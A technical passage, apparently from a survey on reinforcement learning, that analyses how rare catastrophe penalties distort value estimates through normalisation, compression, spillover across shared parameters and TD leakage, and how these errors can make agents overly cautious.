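All the estimates then stay the same. Because the statistics change before the network trains on the new target, the normalised target cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β) in magnitude. At β = 0.0001 the bound is 100, and the −1000 is normalised to −99.5. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) uses β = 0.0003, which gives a bound of 58.

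Normalisation preserves the information about the penalty. In the long run, targets from the risky action alone have a mean of −9.01 and a standard deviation of about 100. Normalisation turns the penalty into −9.95 and the ordinary reward into +0.10, so the average normalised target is 0, which converts back to −9.01. However, normalisation also shrinks the differences between ordinary targets. After the first −1000, two targets that differ by 1 differ by only 0.1 on the network's scale. If no further penalty arrives, σ takes about 35,000 updates to fall back to 2.

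Van Hasselt and colleagues tested Pop-Art on a task with rare extreme targets. A small network had to convert binary inputs into integers from 0 to 1023, but every thousandth sample had a target of 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed such a small step size to stay stable at these extreme targets that it learned almost nothing between them. RMSprop, an adaptive optimiser similar to Adam, did about as badly. Normalisation without the correction to the last layer allowed a larger step size, but errors rose after each extreme target. Pop-Art performed much better than the other three and worked best with β ≈ 0.32, at which no normalised target can exceed 1.5.

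They also trained Double DQN, a variant of DQN, on 57 Atari games. Without clipping, the typical gradient size varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude. Clipping reduced this to almost four orders of magnitude, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than two. Pop-Art scored at least as well as clipping on 32 of the games. The median difference in score was only 0.4 percentage points, so the main gain was that the agent could learn from the true rewards.

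Asterix, another Atari game, provides a natural experiment with a catastrophe penalty. Its score counter has six digits and resets at 1,000,000, so an agent that plays too well receives a reward of −1,000,000 in one step. Schaul and colleagues report that the jumps in Pop-Art's scale, which follows recent targets, led to repeated collapses in performance. Their own method remained stable. It divides the TD error by a scale that they compute from all the data so far:

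σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) E(G²)

Here R is the reward, G is the return, and γ varies because it is 0 at the end of an episode. If every episode lasts 100 steps and ends in −1000, with no other rewards, σ is about 119, and dividing by it shrinks an error of −1000 to −8.4. They stress that the statistics must include an unprecedented reward before the first update that uses it.

Dividing every error by the same number cannot stop a penalty from dominating its batch, because the error for the fall is still a thousand times that of an ordinary transition. The division mainly makes the step size easier to choose, and Adam already does much of that. Across 57 games, the method made no meaningful difference to an agent with a single value estimate, and Schaul and colleagues attribute this mainly to Adam. The method did help greatly when one network learned ten value estimates with different discounts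 and reward scales.

### Compressing the values

A nonlinear transform can reduce the penalty relative to ordinary rewards. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, train the critic on compressed values, using

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

The learner converts the next state's value back to the original scale, discounts it, adds the reward and compresses the result, so the target becomes h(r + γ h⁻¹(max Q(s′, a′))). A value of 1 becomes 0.42 and a value of −1000 becomes −40.6, which reduces the ratio of their magnitudes from 1000 to 96.

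In a deterministic task, converting the learned values back gives exactly the original ones, and Pohlen and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same. Chance breaks this result, because the learner then averages compressed values. For the risky action the average is

0.99 × 0.424 + 0.01 × (−40.64) ≈ 0.014

which converts back to about +0.03 instead of −9.01. The agent now accepts a risk of up to about 1%, ten times what the true values justify. This is a much smaller distortion than that of the Huber loss or reward clipping, but it still gives the action the wrong sign.

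In environments with randomness, the proof that repeated backups converge also requires a discount factor below about 0.02, while the experiments used 0.999. The full system, which also learned from human demonstrations, nevertheless beat the average human on 40 of 42 Atari games. In a test on six of the games, removing the transform made performance significantly worse. Replacing it with Pop-Art did too, possibly because large targets arrived before Pop-Art's statistics had adapted. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compression has since become the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari. Compression suits games with little randomness better than tasks with a small chance of catastrophe.

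### Learning values by classification

A categorical critic whose range includes the penalty can combine bounded gradients with the correct average. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, compare several ways to train one. The simplest, "two-hot", splits each target y between the two nearest values zᵢ and zᵢ₊₁:

pᵢ = (zᵢ₊₁ − y)/(zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ), pᵢ₊₁ = (y − zᵢ)/(zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ)

The weighted average of the two values, with these weights, is exactly y. A softmax turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities p̂ᵢ, which are positive and sum to 1. The loss is the cross-entropy −Σ pᵢ log p̂ᵢ.

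The gradient of this loss with respect to each raw output is p̂ᵢ − pᵢ, which always lies between −1 and 1. A fall worth −1000 therefore produces no larger gradients at the outputs than any other badly predicted transition. Unlike the Huber loss, the cross-entropy is smallest when the network's probabilities match the average target. For the risky action, this puts 99% of the probability at +1 and 1% at −1000, which gives the correct estimate of −9.01.

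Farebrother and colleagues got their best results from HL-Gauss, which spreads each target over about six neighbouring values in the shape of a normal distribution. The range should extend somewhat below the penalty so that it does not cut off part of this distribution. Compared with the squared error, HL-Gauss improved performance by 30% on single Atari games with large networks, by 67% in robotic manipulation and by 40% in the word game Wordle. When one network learned many Atari games, performance rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1. Farebrother and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to better handling of noisy and changing targets. None of these tasks centres on a rare, very large penalty, so the case for using classification with such penalties depends on the arithmetic above.

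C51, an older method, uses the same kind of critic but backs up the whole distribution of returns instead of a single number. A 1% chance of catastrophe then appears as a separate small probability near −1000. A critic trained with squared error gives the same estimate for an action that always returns −9.01 and one that returns −1000 in 1% of cases and averages +1 in the rest.

### Large targets and the ability to keep learning

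Large targets can also leave the network less able to learn later, an effect known as loss of plasticity. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a sequence of changing targets can cause this loss. They trained networks to fit 30 random functions of handwritten digit images, one after another. Small networks fitted each new function less well than the last, while networks with about a million parameters for 1,000 images did not deteriorate. In most of the Atari games tested, agents' networks also became modestly worse at fitting new random targets as training went on.

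In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the targets, which this experiment did not. They trained networks on random targets plus a fixed constant, and then on new random targets. The larger the constant, the worse the networks learned the new task, even when the new targets were centred on zero. Their analysis suggests that the network stores the constant in a single direction of its internal features, and that this direction then dwarfs the differences between inputs.

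The same problem appeared in a DQN agent that received a reward of 1 for classifying an image correctly. With γ = 0.99, every value in this task contains a constant of about 100. The network lost plasticity even with layer normalisation, which standardises the signals inside the network and had reduced the problem in the earlier experiment. Two-hot targets appeared to remove the problem completely. With γ = 0, however, they caused a different problem because the network's predicted probabilities had become too concentrated. Mixing a little uniform probability into the targets fixed this. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that two-hot training has reduced performance.

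Weight growth may add to the damage. The survey describes a hypothesis that large squared errors make a network's weights grow rapidly. The weights could then be hard to shrink, because Adam limits each update to roughly the step size, however large the weight is. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) lists this as one of several proposed causes of plasticity loss, but says the causes are still poorly understood.

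How well these findings apply to a catastrophe penalty depends on how far the penalty spreads. On the slope, every state within 100 steps of the edge has a value between −1000 and about −370, so the targets have a large negative mean, as in the 2024 experiments. In the level corridor with a max backup, only one action has a value of −1000, and the mean can stay close to zero. Lyle and colleagues did not test rare spikes like this, which may harm training through large updates rather than a large mean.

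When the targets have a large mean, a simple remedy is to set the initial bias of the last layer to the average return in early data, which leaves the reward unchanged. Schaul and colleagues tried this on Skiing, a game with large negative rewards, where a network that started with values near zero could take 500 million frames to get the average value right. In preliminary runs, the remedy removed this delay, and the agent surpassed human-level performance after 2 billion frames.

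## Spillover onto safe states through shared parameters

When a network learns that an action is fatal, part of the penalty can reach safe states in two stages. First, the update also shifts other estimates, which is called spillover. Bootstrapping then uses the shifted estimates to compute targets for further states, which is called leakage propagation.

### How one update moves other values

A gradient step on state s and action a changes the weights by αδ∇Q(s, a). The estimate for any other state s̄ and action ā depends on the same weights, so it moves as well:

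change in Q(s̄, ā) ≈ α × δ × [∇Q(s̄, ā) · ∇Q(s, a)]

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) derive this as a first-order approximation in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*. The term in brackets is the inner product of the two gradients. It is large when both estimates respond strongly to the same weights in the same direction, and zero when they share no weights, as in a table. In a linear critic, the inner product of a pair's gradient with itself is the same ‖x‖² that determines whether an update overshoots. The matrix of all these products is called the neural tangent kernel.

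In a linear critic, the gradient is the feature vector, so the formula is exact. Suppose a fatal pair and a safe pair have feature vectors of length 1 with an inner product of 0.2, and the step size is 0.1. The first fall has a TD error of −1000, so it lowers the fatal pair's value by 100 and the safe pair's by 20. If the learner keeps training only on the fall, the fatal pair's value approaches −1000 and the safe pair's approaches −200.

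A learner normally trains on safe transitions too. Suppose each round contains one update on the fall and one on the safe pair, whose correct target is 0, and both updates are computed from the same estimates. The safe pair's estimated value drops to −78 after ten rounds before it recovers, and it takes about 75 rounds to get back within 1 of zero.

The recovery is complete because the two feature vectors differ, so the critic can fit both values. If the vectors were identical, the critic would have to give both pairs the same value. With falls making up 1% of the data, minimizing squared error would set that value to −10, which is 10 too low for the safe pair and 990 too high for the fatal one. Further training would not correct either error.

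For a deep network, the formula holds only for small steps, and the inner products change during training. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) studies infinitely wide networks, where the inner products stay constant, and gives an exact solution for training on changing batches with frozen targets. Even in this simplified setting, the choice and order of batches significantly affect the final values. The same fall can therefore produce a different critic if it appears in the last batch rather than much earlier.

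### Why the maximum stops protecting

In the level corridor, a max backup keeps the −1000 out of the value of state 1 because moving away still has a value of 0. Spillover can lower the value of moving away too. The table shows the linear example applied to the two actions at state 1 when the safe action receives no updates.

| | Table, fully trained | Shared weights, one fall | Shared weights, many falls |
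|---|---|---|---|
| "Toward" at state 1 | −1000 | −100 | −1000 |
| "Away" at state 1 | 0 | −20 | −200 |
| Maximum | 0 | −20 | −200 |
| Target for stepping from 2 to 1 | 0 | −19.8 | −198 |

The maximum still excludes the fatal action, but the value estimate for the best remaining action now includes part of the penalty. This lowers the estimate for state 2 as well, even though the agent can turn round at state 1.

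Uneven spillover does less harm. If two safe actions start with equal values and one value falls by 20 and the other by 5, the maximum falls by only 5. A max backup therefore passes on only the part of the error that all the good actions share.

The design of the critic affects how large this shared part is. A linear critic with separate weights for each action has none. A fall lowers the value of "toward" at states 2 and 3 as well, but the value of "away" stays at 0 in every state, and so does the maximum. DQN has separate output weights for each action, but all actions share its lower layers, so spillover between actions can only happen through those layers. This spillover is probably common, because the actions in a state often have similar values and the network can predict them from the same features. In continuous control, the critic usually takes the action as an input instead of having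 a separate output for each action.

Training on safe states corrects a shared error slowly when the error also lowers the targets. Suppose spillover has lowered every safe estimate in the corridor by 20. The target for a safe step is 0.99 × (−20) = −19.8, so the TD error is only 0.2. If each update changed only one state's estimate, with a step size of 0.1, halving the shift would take 693 updates per state, compared with 7 if the targets were observed returns of 0.

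One unaffected state speeds up the correction. If state 30 still has a value of 0, "away" at state 29 gets a target of 0, then "away" at state 28 does, and so on toward the cliff. The penalty also spreads one state at a time. A goal that ends the episode is another reliable source of corrections, because the target for reaching it contains no estimate.

### An experiment with walls

In *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) isolated the second stage in an experiment without a maximum. Their agent moved 20 units at a time, in random directions, through a rectangle of 400 by 300 units. The rectangle contained walls and one or more small circles that gave a reward of +30. There were no penalties, so the errors below have the opposite sign to those a catastrophe would cause.

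Penedones and colleagues trained a small network to predict the value of each position under the random policy from the agent's coordinates, with a discount factor of 0.99. The training data were 100 trajectories of up to 2,000 steps from random starting points. They trained the network once with Monte Carlo regression, which used the return that followed each state, and once with TD, which used a bootstrapped target. They checked both against a reference map in which the value at each grid point was the average return over 1,000 simulated trajectories.

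In one layout, a wall that the agent could never cross divided the space into two rooms, with a reward only in the lower one. The true value was therefore 0 throughout the upper room. But points just on either side of the wall have almost the same coordinates, and a smooth network can't jump from a high value to 0 between them. Monte Carlo regression and TD both overestimated values in the upper room next to the wall. The error stayed in a narrow strip there under Monte Carlo regression but spread far into the room under TD.

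The same thing happened in an S-shaped layout with two reward zones. The middle corridor should have had values near zero, but TD overestimated them because value leaked through the walls on both sides.

Replacing the reward with a catastrophe turns the overestimate into an underestimate. For a fixed policy, flipping the sign of every reward flips the sign of every value, and a tanh network can flip the sign of its predictions by flipping the sign of its last layer's parameters. The network would therefore undervalue a footpath well away from a drop, even though a solid railing makes the path safe. This symmetry doesn't hold for max backups, which treat overestimates and underestimates differently.

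The data came from the policy under evaluation, so the experiment lacked the off-policy part of the deadly triad. TD converged, but its value estimates were wrong for some states whose correct values the network could easily represent.

### How far the error travels

Penedones and colleagues also solved a simple case exactly. An agent moves along a chain of states 0, 1, 2 and so on. It steps away from state 0 with probability p and toward it with probability q = 1 − p, except at state 0, where it always steps to state 1. Every reward is 0, so every true value is 0. The critic has to give state 0 a wrong value E, as the network did beside the wall, but it can set all other values freely.

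At each free state, TD settles where the value equals the discounted average of its neighbours. The same condition held for an exploring agent in the corridor, so the solution has the same form:

V(s) = E rˢ, with r = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2pγ)

An approximation error at state 0 therefore spreads exactly as a real penalty at that state would. The table gives the result for p = 0.4 and a forced error of −100.

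| Discount factor | r | Error 1 step away | 10 steps away | 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.734 | −73.4 | −4.5 | ≈ 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.956 | −95.6 | −63.5 | −10.4 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | −99.5 | −95.2 | −78.1 |

Monte Carlo regression would give 0 in every column, because every observed return is 0. As the discount factor approaches 1, r also approaches 1, and the whole chain takes on the wrong value. Raising the discount factor was the effective way to make a real penalty reach early decisions, but it also carries errors further.

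How far an error leaks depends just as much on the policy. An agent with an exploration rate of 0.1 that otherwise walks away from the cliff has p = 0.95 and r = 0.052. Each step multiplies the error by r, so an error of −100 shrinks to −5.2 after one step and −0.3 after two. Errors leak furthest under a policy that keeps returning to the badly estimated region, as a random policy does.

Under a max backup, this error would not spread, because state 1 would take its value from state 2. A forced error of +100 would spread as 100 × 0.99ˢ. A negative error spreads through a max backup only if spillover has already lowered the value of every option, which one large update to shared weights can do.

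### The loss behind the leakage

Why would training settle on a solution with errors everywhere when it could have an error in only one place? Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, gives an answer for a restricted class of policies. Write e(s) for the difference between the estimated and the true value of a state. On average, TD then performs gradient descent on

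γ × ½ E[(e(s′) − e(s))²] + (1 − γ) × E[e(s)²]

where the averages run over the states the policy visits and the states that follow them. The second term is the ordinary mean squared error. The first, the Dirichlet norm, measures how much the error changes from one state to the next, and it is zero if every estimate is wrong by the same amount. At γ = 0.99 it has 99 times the weight of the other.

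In the chain the two terms conflict. To minimise the squared error, all the free values should be 0. To minimise the Dirichlet norm, they should all equal the forced error. For p = 0.4, γ = 0.99 and a forced error of −100, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Estimates | Mean squared error | Loss that TD minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Only state 0 wrong | 1,667 | 1,667 |
| Every state wrong by −100 | 10,000 | 100 |
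| TD solution | 8,153 | 90 |

The most accurate set of estimates has by far the highest loss, because the agent often crosses between state 0 and state 1, where the error jumps. TD's solution has almost five times the minimum mean squared error, or 2.2 times the minimum root mean squared error. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's 1997 bounds allow a root mean squared error of up to 100 times the minimum, or 7.1 times in a tighter version. Penedones and colleagues note that these bounds hold but don't by themselves show when leakage occurs.

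Ollivier's theorem requires a reversible policy, meaning that the agent can undo any move with some probability and, over the long run, moves between any two states equally often in each direction. A random walk in a maze satisfies this, but a fall off a cliff doesn't, because the agent can't climb back up. The theorem therefore applies to movement among the safe states but not to the fall. The chain formula doesn't depend on the theorem, because the formula follows directly from the TD update.

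### Features that separate lookalike states

If leakage starts where the network fails to distinguish nearby points, better input features should reduce it. Penedones and colleagues tested this by splitting their network into an embedding, which converts the coordinates into two new numbers, and a value network that takes those numbers as input. They trained or designed the embedding beforehand, then froze it.

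For the S-shaped layout, a hand-designed embedding pulled the corridors apart at the walls. TD learned much sharper values on top of this embedding, and its error fell greatly. The result confirmed the diagnosis, but designing the embedding required knowing the map.

Two other embeddings used only the recorded trajectories, without the rewards. One came from a classifier that predicted how many steps apart two states were, with pairs from different episodes counted as very far apart. The other came from a network that predicted the agent's average discounted future position, a version of successor features. Two points on opposite sides of a wall lead to different future positions, so these features distinguish them. Both embeddings reduced the error significantly, though less than the hand-made one. Training the successor features by TD would have brought back the leakage, so Penedones and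 colleagues trained them on Monte Carlo targets.

They do not claim that this extends to complex tasks with high-dimensional inputs. These embeddings separate states that look alike but are far apart in time, such as a path and the drop behind its railing. Catastrophe penalties pose a further difficulty at an open edge, where the last safe position is one step from the fall, so the classifier would keep the two close together.

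### Interference measured in deep networks

Researchers have measured how strongly updates in deep networks affect other states, an effect usually called interference. In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020), Bengio, Pineau and Precup updated a network on one transition from an Atari game (Ms. Pac-Man, Asterix or Seaquest) and measured how the loss changed on transitions up to 30 steps before or after it.

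When the targets were fixed, taken from a trained agent or from observed returns, an update also tended to reduce the loss on neighbouring transitions, especially within ten steps. With Q-learning's bootstrapped targets, this effect was less than a tenth as large and faded faster, and with two of the optimisers it was slightly negative. A later study, *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes such agents as performing "updates similar to those of a lookup table". In networks trained by policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly, an update at one state affected other states more strongly.

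Bengio and colleagues suspect that bootstrapping causes the weak interference by giving nearby states TD errors of opposite sign. To first order, the effect of an update at x on the loss at y is proportional to

δₓ × δᵧ × [∇V(x) · ∇V(y)]

When two states' gradients overlap and their errors have opposite signs, correcting one state's value increases the other's error. A catastrophe penalty creates this situation. After the first fall in the linear example, the fatal pair has an error of −900 and the safe pair an error of +20, so each update partly reverses the other. In tests on Ms. Pac-Man, networks with both strong gradient overlap and frequent changes in the error's sign between neighbours scored much worse.

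Even weak interference can still matter when the TD error is a thousand times the usual size. With an inner product of 0.01 instead of 0.2, the first fall would still lower the safe pair's value by 1, as much as an ordinary reward. St-Arnaud and colleagues similarly conclude from earlier kernel analysis that reducing large TD errors can interfere significantly with other values.

Small shifts also affect decisions surprisingly often. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that, in a typical run of DQN on Atari, a single gradient update changes the highest-valued action in about 10% of states. Weak interference could explain this if the best two actions are often nearly tied. In the level corridor, every safe action is tied at 0, so even tiny spillover determines which way a greedy agent walks.

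Averages can also hide rare but severe interference. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang et al., 2023) measures how much an update raises the squared TD errors on a sample of stored transitions, then averages over only the worst 10% of training phases, because a few bad phases can destabilise learning. This measure correlated with unstable performance across a range of network designs. It suits catastrophe penalties, whose largest updates are rare by design.

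None of this work isolates the effect of a single reward of −1000 in otherwise ordinary data. The measurements show that an update for one state also changes the values of other states, and that bootstrapping affects how those values change. To find how far a catastrophe penalty shifts them, readers still have to calculate it from the formula or test the particular network.

### What counteracts spillover

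The most direct remedy is to train on data from the safe states. Achiam and colleagues describe how, when state-action pairs are missing from the data, only generalisation changes their values, and bootstrapping passes the resulting errors on to other pairs. Safe states near a cliff are especially vulnerable to these errors because an agent that has learned to stay away stops collecting data there.

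The learner also needs enough time to use those data. Under the squared error, the safe pair's value in the linear example dropped to −78 because the fall's error was so large. With the Huber loss and a threshold of 1, a fall changes the shared parameters no more than an ordinary error does. The safe pair's value then settles only 0.2 below zero while the fatal pair's value is still dropping, because the safe pair's own updates cancel the rest of the spillover. However, the Huber loss slows learning and tends to underweight rare catastrophes.

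More localized features reduce the overlap between states. Liu and colleagues trained agents in two unconnected rooms where the best policies were opposite, moving the agent to the second room a third of the way through training. DQN's performance in the first room collapsed, although its input included the room number. They also tested a linear learner with tile coding, which divides the input into fixed overlapping regions and gives each its own weight. This learner used separate features for the two rooms, and its performance in the first room did not drop.

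Features that separate states too sharply prevent useful generalization. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that a network with no interference between states can't extrapolate at all. An agent with such a network would have to fall off every cliff to learn that each is dangerous. Spillover onto a second cliff is useful, but the gradient formula has no term that separates it from spillover onto a safe footpath.

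A target network helps by holding the targets for safe states fixed between refreshes. Suppose all safe estimates have dropped from 0 to −20 since the last refresh. The frozen copy still has them at 0, so the TD error at a safe pair is 20 instead of the 0.2 that the current critic would give, which makes the correction a hundred times stronger. This lasts only until the next refresh, when the copy takes on whatever spillover remains. Achiam and colleagues speculate that target networks work partly by keeping bad updates from spreading quickly, which leaves time for them to average out. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) addresses the separate question of whether the estimates converge.

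Some methods change the update to cancel spillover. Achiam and colleagues multiply the TD errors in a batch by the inverse of the matrix of gradient inner products. In the linear example, an ordinary step moves the weights by −100 times the fatal pair's features. The corrected step uses −104.2 times those features plus 20.8 times the safe pair's, which lowers the fatal pair's value by exactly 100 and leaves the safe pair's value unchanged. On simulated robots, their algorithm performed at or near the state of the art without a target network. The algorithm requires a lot of computation, and it prevents spillover only onto pairs in the batch.

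*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) adds a loss term that discourages changes to the critic's outputs on a second batch while it trains on the first. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes this as suppressing the off-diagonal entries of the kernel. The method reduced unintended changes and improved learning in several families of tasks. But it also suppresses useful generalisation, and *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* found that reducing such changes can lower performance because they also drive exploration.

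Adjusting the TD target can also stop leakage. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (Penedones, Riquelme et al., 2019) describes a method that trains several networks on observed returns and uses the spread of their predictions as a confidence interval for each state's value. The learner uses the TD target if it falls inside the interval and the interval's midpoint otherwise. In tests ranging from toy problems to Atari, this method was usually competitive with the better of TD and Monte Carlo regression.

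Using observed returns everywhere would avoid the leakage but make estimates of rare penalties very noisy. Suppose ten paths lead to the same risky junction, and the agent has taken each one equally often. A tabular TD learner estimates the risk after the junction from all the visits combined, while Monte Carlo regression estimates each path's value from a tenth of the data, with ten times the variance. The adaptive method can also fail if the recorded returns from a state happen to include no falls. All the networks may then produce similar values that are too high, in which case the learner will reject a correct TD target.

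### When safe neighbours hide a fatal state

The inner product is the same in both directions, so updates on safe pairs also move the fatal one. Suppose the linear critic first trains on falls alone until the fatal pair reaches −1000, and afterwards on the safe pair alone until it returns to 0. If c is the inner product of their features, the fatal pair ends up at

−1000 × (1 − c²)

With c = 0.2 the remaining penalty is −960, so the loss hardly matters. With c = 0.9 it is −190, so the critic has lost four fifths of the penalty even though no data contradicted it. Several safe neighbours together can erase the penalty completely. If the fatal pair's features are an average of theirs, its estimate is the same average of their values, and it returns to 0 when their values do.

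Penedones and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in the two-room layout. TD seemed to underestimate the value of the room that contained the reward, as if the zero values from the other room had leaked into it. If the room contained a catastrophe instead of a reward, the same error would make it look safer than it is.

Successful avoidance makes this error more likely. Lipton and colleagues argue that a network can forget catastrophes even if the replay buffer keeps every one, because states the learned policy never visits eventually make up a vanishing share of the data. In their experiments, DQN kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as it kept learning, even on toy problems.

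Lipton and colleagues store dangerous states in a separate buffer and draw half of each batch from it to train a second network that predicts catastrophes. Keeping falls in the critic's own batches would also work in the linear example. The two pairs have different features, so the critic eventually learns the right value for both from any steady share of falls, though a smaller share takes longer. Extra falls help less if the critic can't distinguish the pairs. Raising the share of falls from 1% to 50% then moves the pairs' common value from −10 to −500, which makes the fatal state look more dangerous but also makes the safe state look far worse than it is.

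## When agents become too cautious

Spillover and leakage can make a critic's values far too low for safe states. These errors affect behaviour only if they change which action has the highest value. Inferring errors in the values from behaviour is harder, because an agent that avoids a harmless-looking place may have correct values and a good reason to avoid it.

### A test for unwarranted caution

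Suppose the agent in the dry corridor can collect a one-off reward of 10 by stepping from state 2 to state 1. In the earlier spillover example, the estimate for walking away from state 1 dropped to −200 after many falls without any safe data. Stepping into state 1 then has an estimated value of 10 + 0.99 × (−200) = −188, so the agent stays out.

One can check whether this caution is warranted by measuring the return of a policy known to be safe, such as stepping in and then walking away for good. One can compute this return exactly in a small task, or estimate it in a larger one by averaging many simulated runs with the same rewards and discount factor. The result is a lower bound on the optimal value, because the best policy does at least as well. Here the bound is 10, so the critic's estimate is at least 198 too low. The agent gets a return of 0 by staying out, which is 10 less than it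 would get from the safe policy.

On the icy floor, where the agent slips on 5% of steps, no policy is completely safe next to the edge. State 1 has a true value of −52.6, and trying to step in is worth about −40 despite the reward, so the agent is right to stay out.

The simulated policy should match the policy the agent will follow when its falls matter. On the dry floor, a value of −52.6 for state 1 is also correct while the agent explores at a rate of 0.1, so the caution is unwarranted only after exploration stops.

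The evidence that the policy is safe also matters. If its true risk of a fall is 0.1% per run, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs will contain no falls. Concluding with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a fall. Even then, with a penalty of −1000, the expected penalty could still be up to 1 per run.

An error in the critic is only one of several causes of avoidance, and the test helps to tell them apart:

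| Cause of avoidance | Example | Learned value compared with the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the critic | Spillover lowers a safe state to −200 | Far too low |
| Expected penalty outweighs the task | A 1% chance of −1000 for a reward of 5 | Correct |
| Risk from exploration | Random steps beside a cliff | Correct for the exploring agent, too low for a careful one |
| Too little reward for acting | The penalty is the only reward in the task | Correct |

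The causes need different remedies. If the expected penalty outweighs the reward for the task, training the critic better will not change the behaviour, and the designer has to decide whether the penalty reflects the real harm. If acting brings no reward, standing still is already optimal. *RLVP* (2026) shows this in a controlled sweep. Task success fell to zero in every training run with a penalty and no reward for the outcome, whereas every version without a penalty kept making progress.

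### What correct values look like near a catastrophe

*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) computes exact values for a simple gambling problem. The state is a stock, such as savings, and the process ends in catastrophe when the stock reaches zero. At each step the agent chooses between a safe action with a fixed result and a risky one that may raise or lower the stock. The reward is the change in the stock, and the agent maximises its expected discounted return.

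In the main example of a growing environment, the safe action adds 1. The risky action adds 24 with probability 65% and loses 30 otherwise, for an average gain of 5.1. The discount factor is 0.95 and the catastrophe has a value of −100. Although the risky action gains more on average, the optimal policy takes the safe action in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe, because one loss there would lead to the catastrophe. It takes the risky action in states farther away.

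Caution is therefore warranted in those 30 states, but an agent that never gambled would lose up to 82 in states far from zero. Taking the safe action forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20, whereas gambling far from the boundary is worth nearly 5.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 102. The explicit penalty is only about half of what a wealthy agent would lose through ruin, because the agent would also lose future rewards worth about 102.

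In a declining environment, exact values favour gambling near the catastrophe. The safe action loses 16. The risky action wins 30 with probability 40% and otherwise loses 50, for an average loss of 18. The catastrophe has a value of −100,000. In the 16 states nearest it, the safe action leads straight to the catastrophe and is worth about −95,000. Gambling is worth between about −87,000 and −89,000, because a win delays the catastrophe and discounting shrinks a later penalty. Chen found gambling in the states nearest the catastrophe in all 69 declining environments. A critic that valued the safe action more highly in those states would be wrong, even though each gamble loses more on average.

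Chen also measures the ratio of the value the agent loses from a bad gamble to the value it gains from a good one. In the growth example, this ratio settles at about 2.23 far from the boundary. The paper's title comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of human choice in which losses weigh roughly twice as much as equal gains. Here the asymmetry comes entirely from the possibility of ruin and the sizes of the payoffs, without any preference for safety.

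Changing the catastrophe's value did not change the settled ratio, because the penalty cancels out of it. When gains and losses are equal in size, Chen's equation is the same quadratic as the one for an exploring agent in the corridor, whose values are proportional to the penalty times rᵈ. One step toward the edge therefore loses 1/r times as much value as one step away gains. At an exploration rate of 0.1, the ratio is about 19 whether the penalty is −100 or −1,000,000. The penalty's size still matters when the agent weighs these values against other rewards.

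A tabular Q-learning agent, trained for 500,000 episodes with half its actions random, showed the same pattern. Its values correlated with the exact values at 0.98 in the growth example and 1.00 in the decline example. A table has no shared parameters, so spillover cannot explain this caution. A high correlation does not rule out unwarranted caution, because the correlation would still be perfect if every learned value were 100 too low. Testing for it requires the differences between the learned and exact values.

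### Why excess caution can maintain itself

An overestimate tends to correct itself, because a greedy agent tries the overvalued action and finds out what it is worth. An underestimate persists, because the agent avoids the action and collects no data that could raise the estimate.

Random exploration can correct an overly negative estimate, but slowly. The corridor agent estimates the value of stepping in at −188, when the true value is 10. If each visit supplied the correct target and the step size were 0.1, the estimate would rise above zero after 29 visits. If the agent faces this choice once per episode and has an exploration rate of 10%, it steps in by chance in 5% of episodes, so the correction takes about 580 episodes. At an exploration rate of 1%, it takes about 5,800.

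Longer paths are much harder to rediscover. If the agent undervalues all three steps of a safe passage, it has to choose "forward" at random three times in a row to cross it. At an exploration rate of 10%, this happens once in 8,000 attempts, and at 1%, once in 8 million.

The fall that caused the error also stays in the replay buffer, for a million steps if the buffer holds a million transitions. A few safe visits may raise the safe estimate, but they also raise the fatal one, and the next replay of the fall pushes both back down. Only plenty of safe data would end this cycle, and an agent that avoids the area collects very little.

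*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes how heavy penalties early in training confine an agent's later data to a narrow region of the state space, so its policy stays conservative. The experiments included constrained policy optimization, which maximises reward while keeping the expected cost of failures below a limit. Lowering the limit made failures rarer and policies more conservative. At a limit of 0.01, the agent learned nothing about the task and stopped moving.

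Resetting an agent is a poor way to correct excessive caution. In the same work, resetting a DQN agent for this purpose led to significantly more failures during training, presumably because the reset erased the agent's justified caution along with the unjustified caution.

Avoidance can sustain itself even without bootstrapping. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) simulates a learner that can decline to answer a question and receives a penalty for wrong answers. The learner uses policy gradients, so no value estimate carries the penalty backward. At a penalty of 4.5, the best policy would have answered 46.9% of the questions, but the learner ended up answering none. As the title suggests, declining removes the signal that would teach the learner which questions are worth answering.

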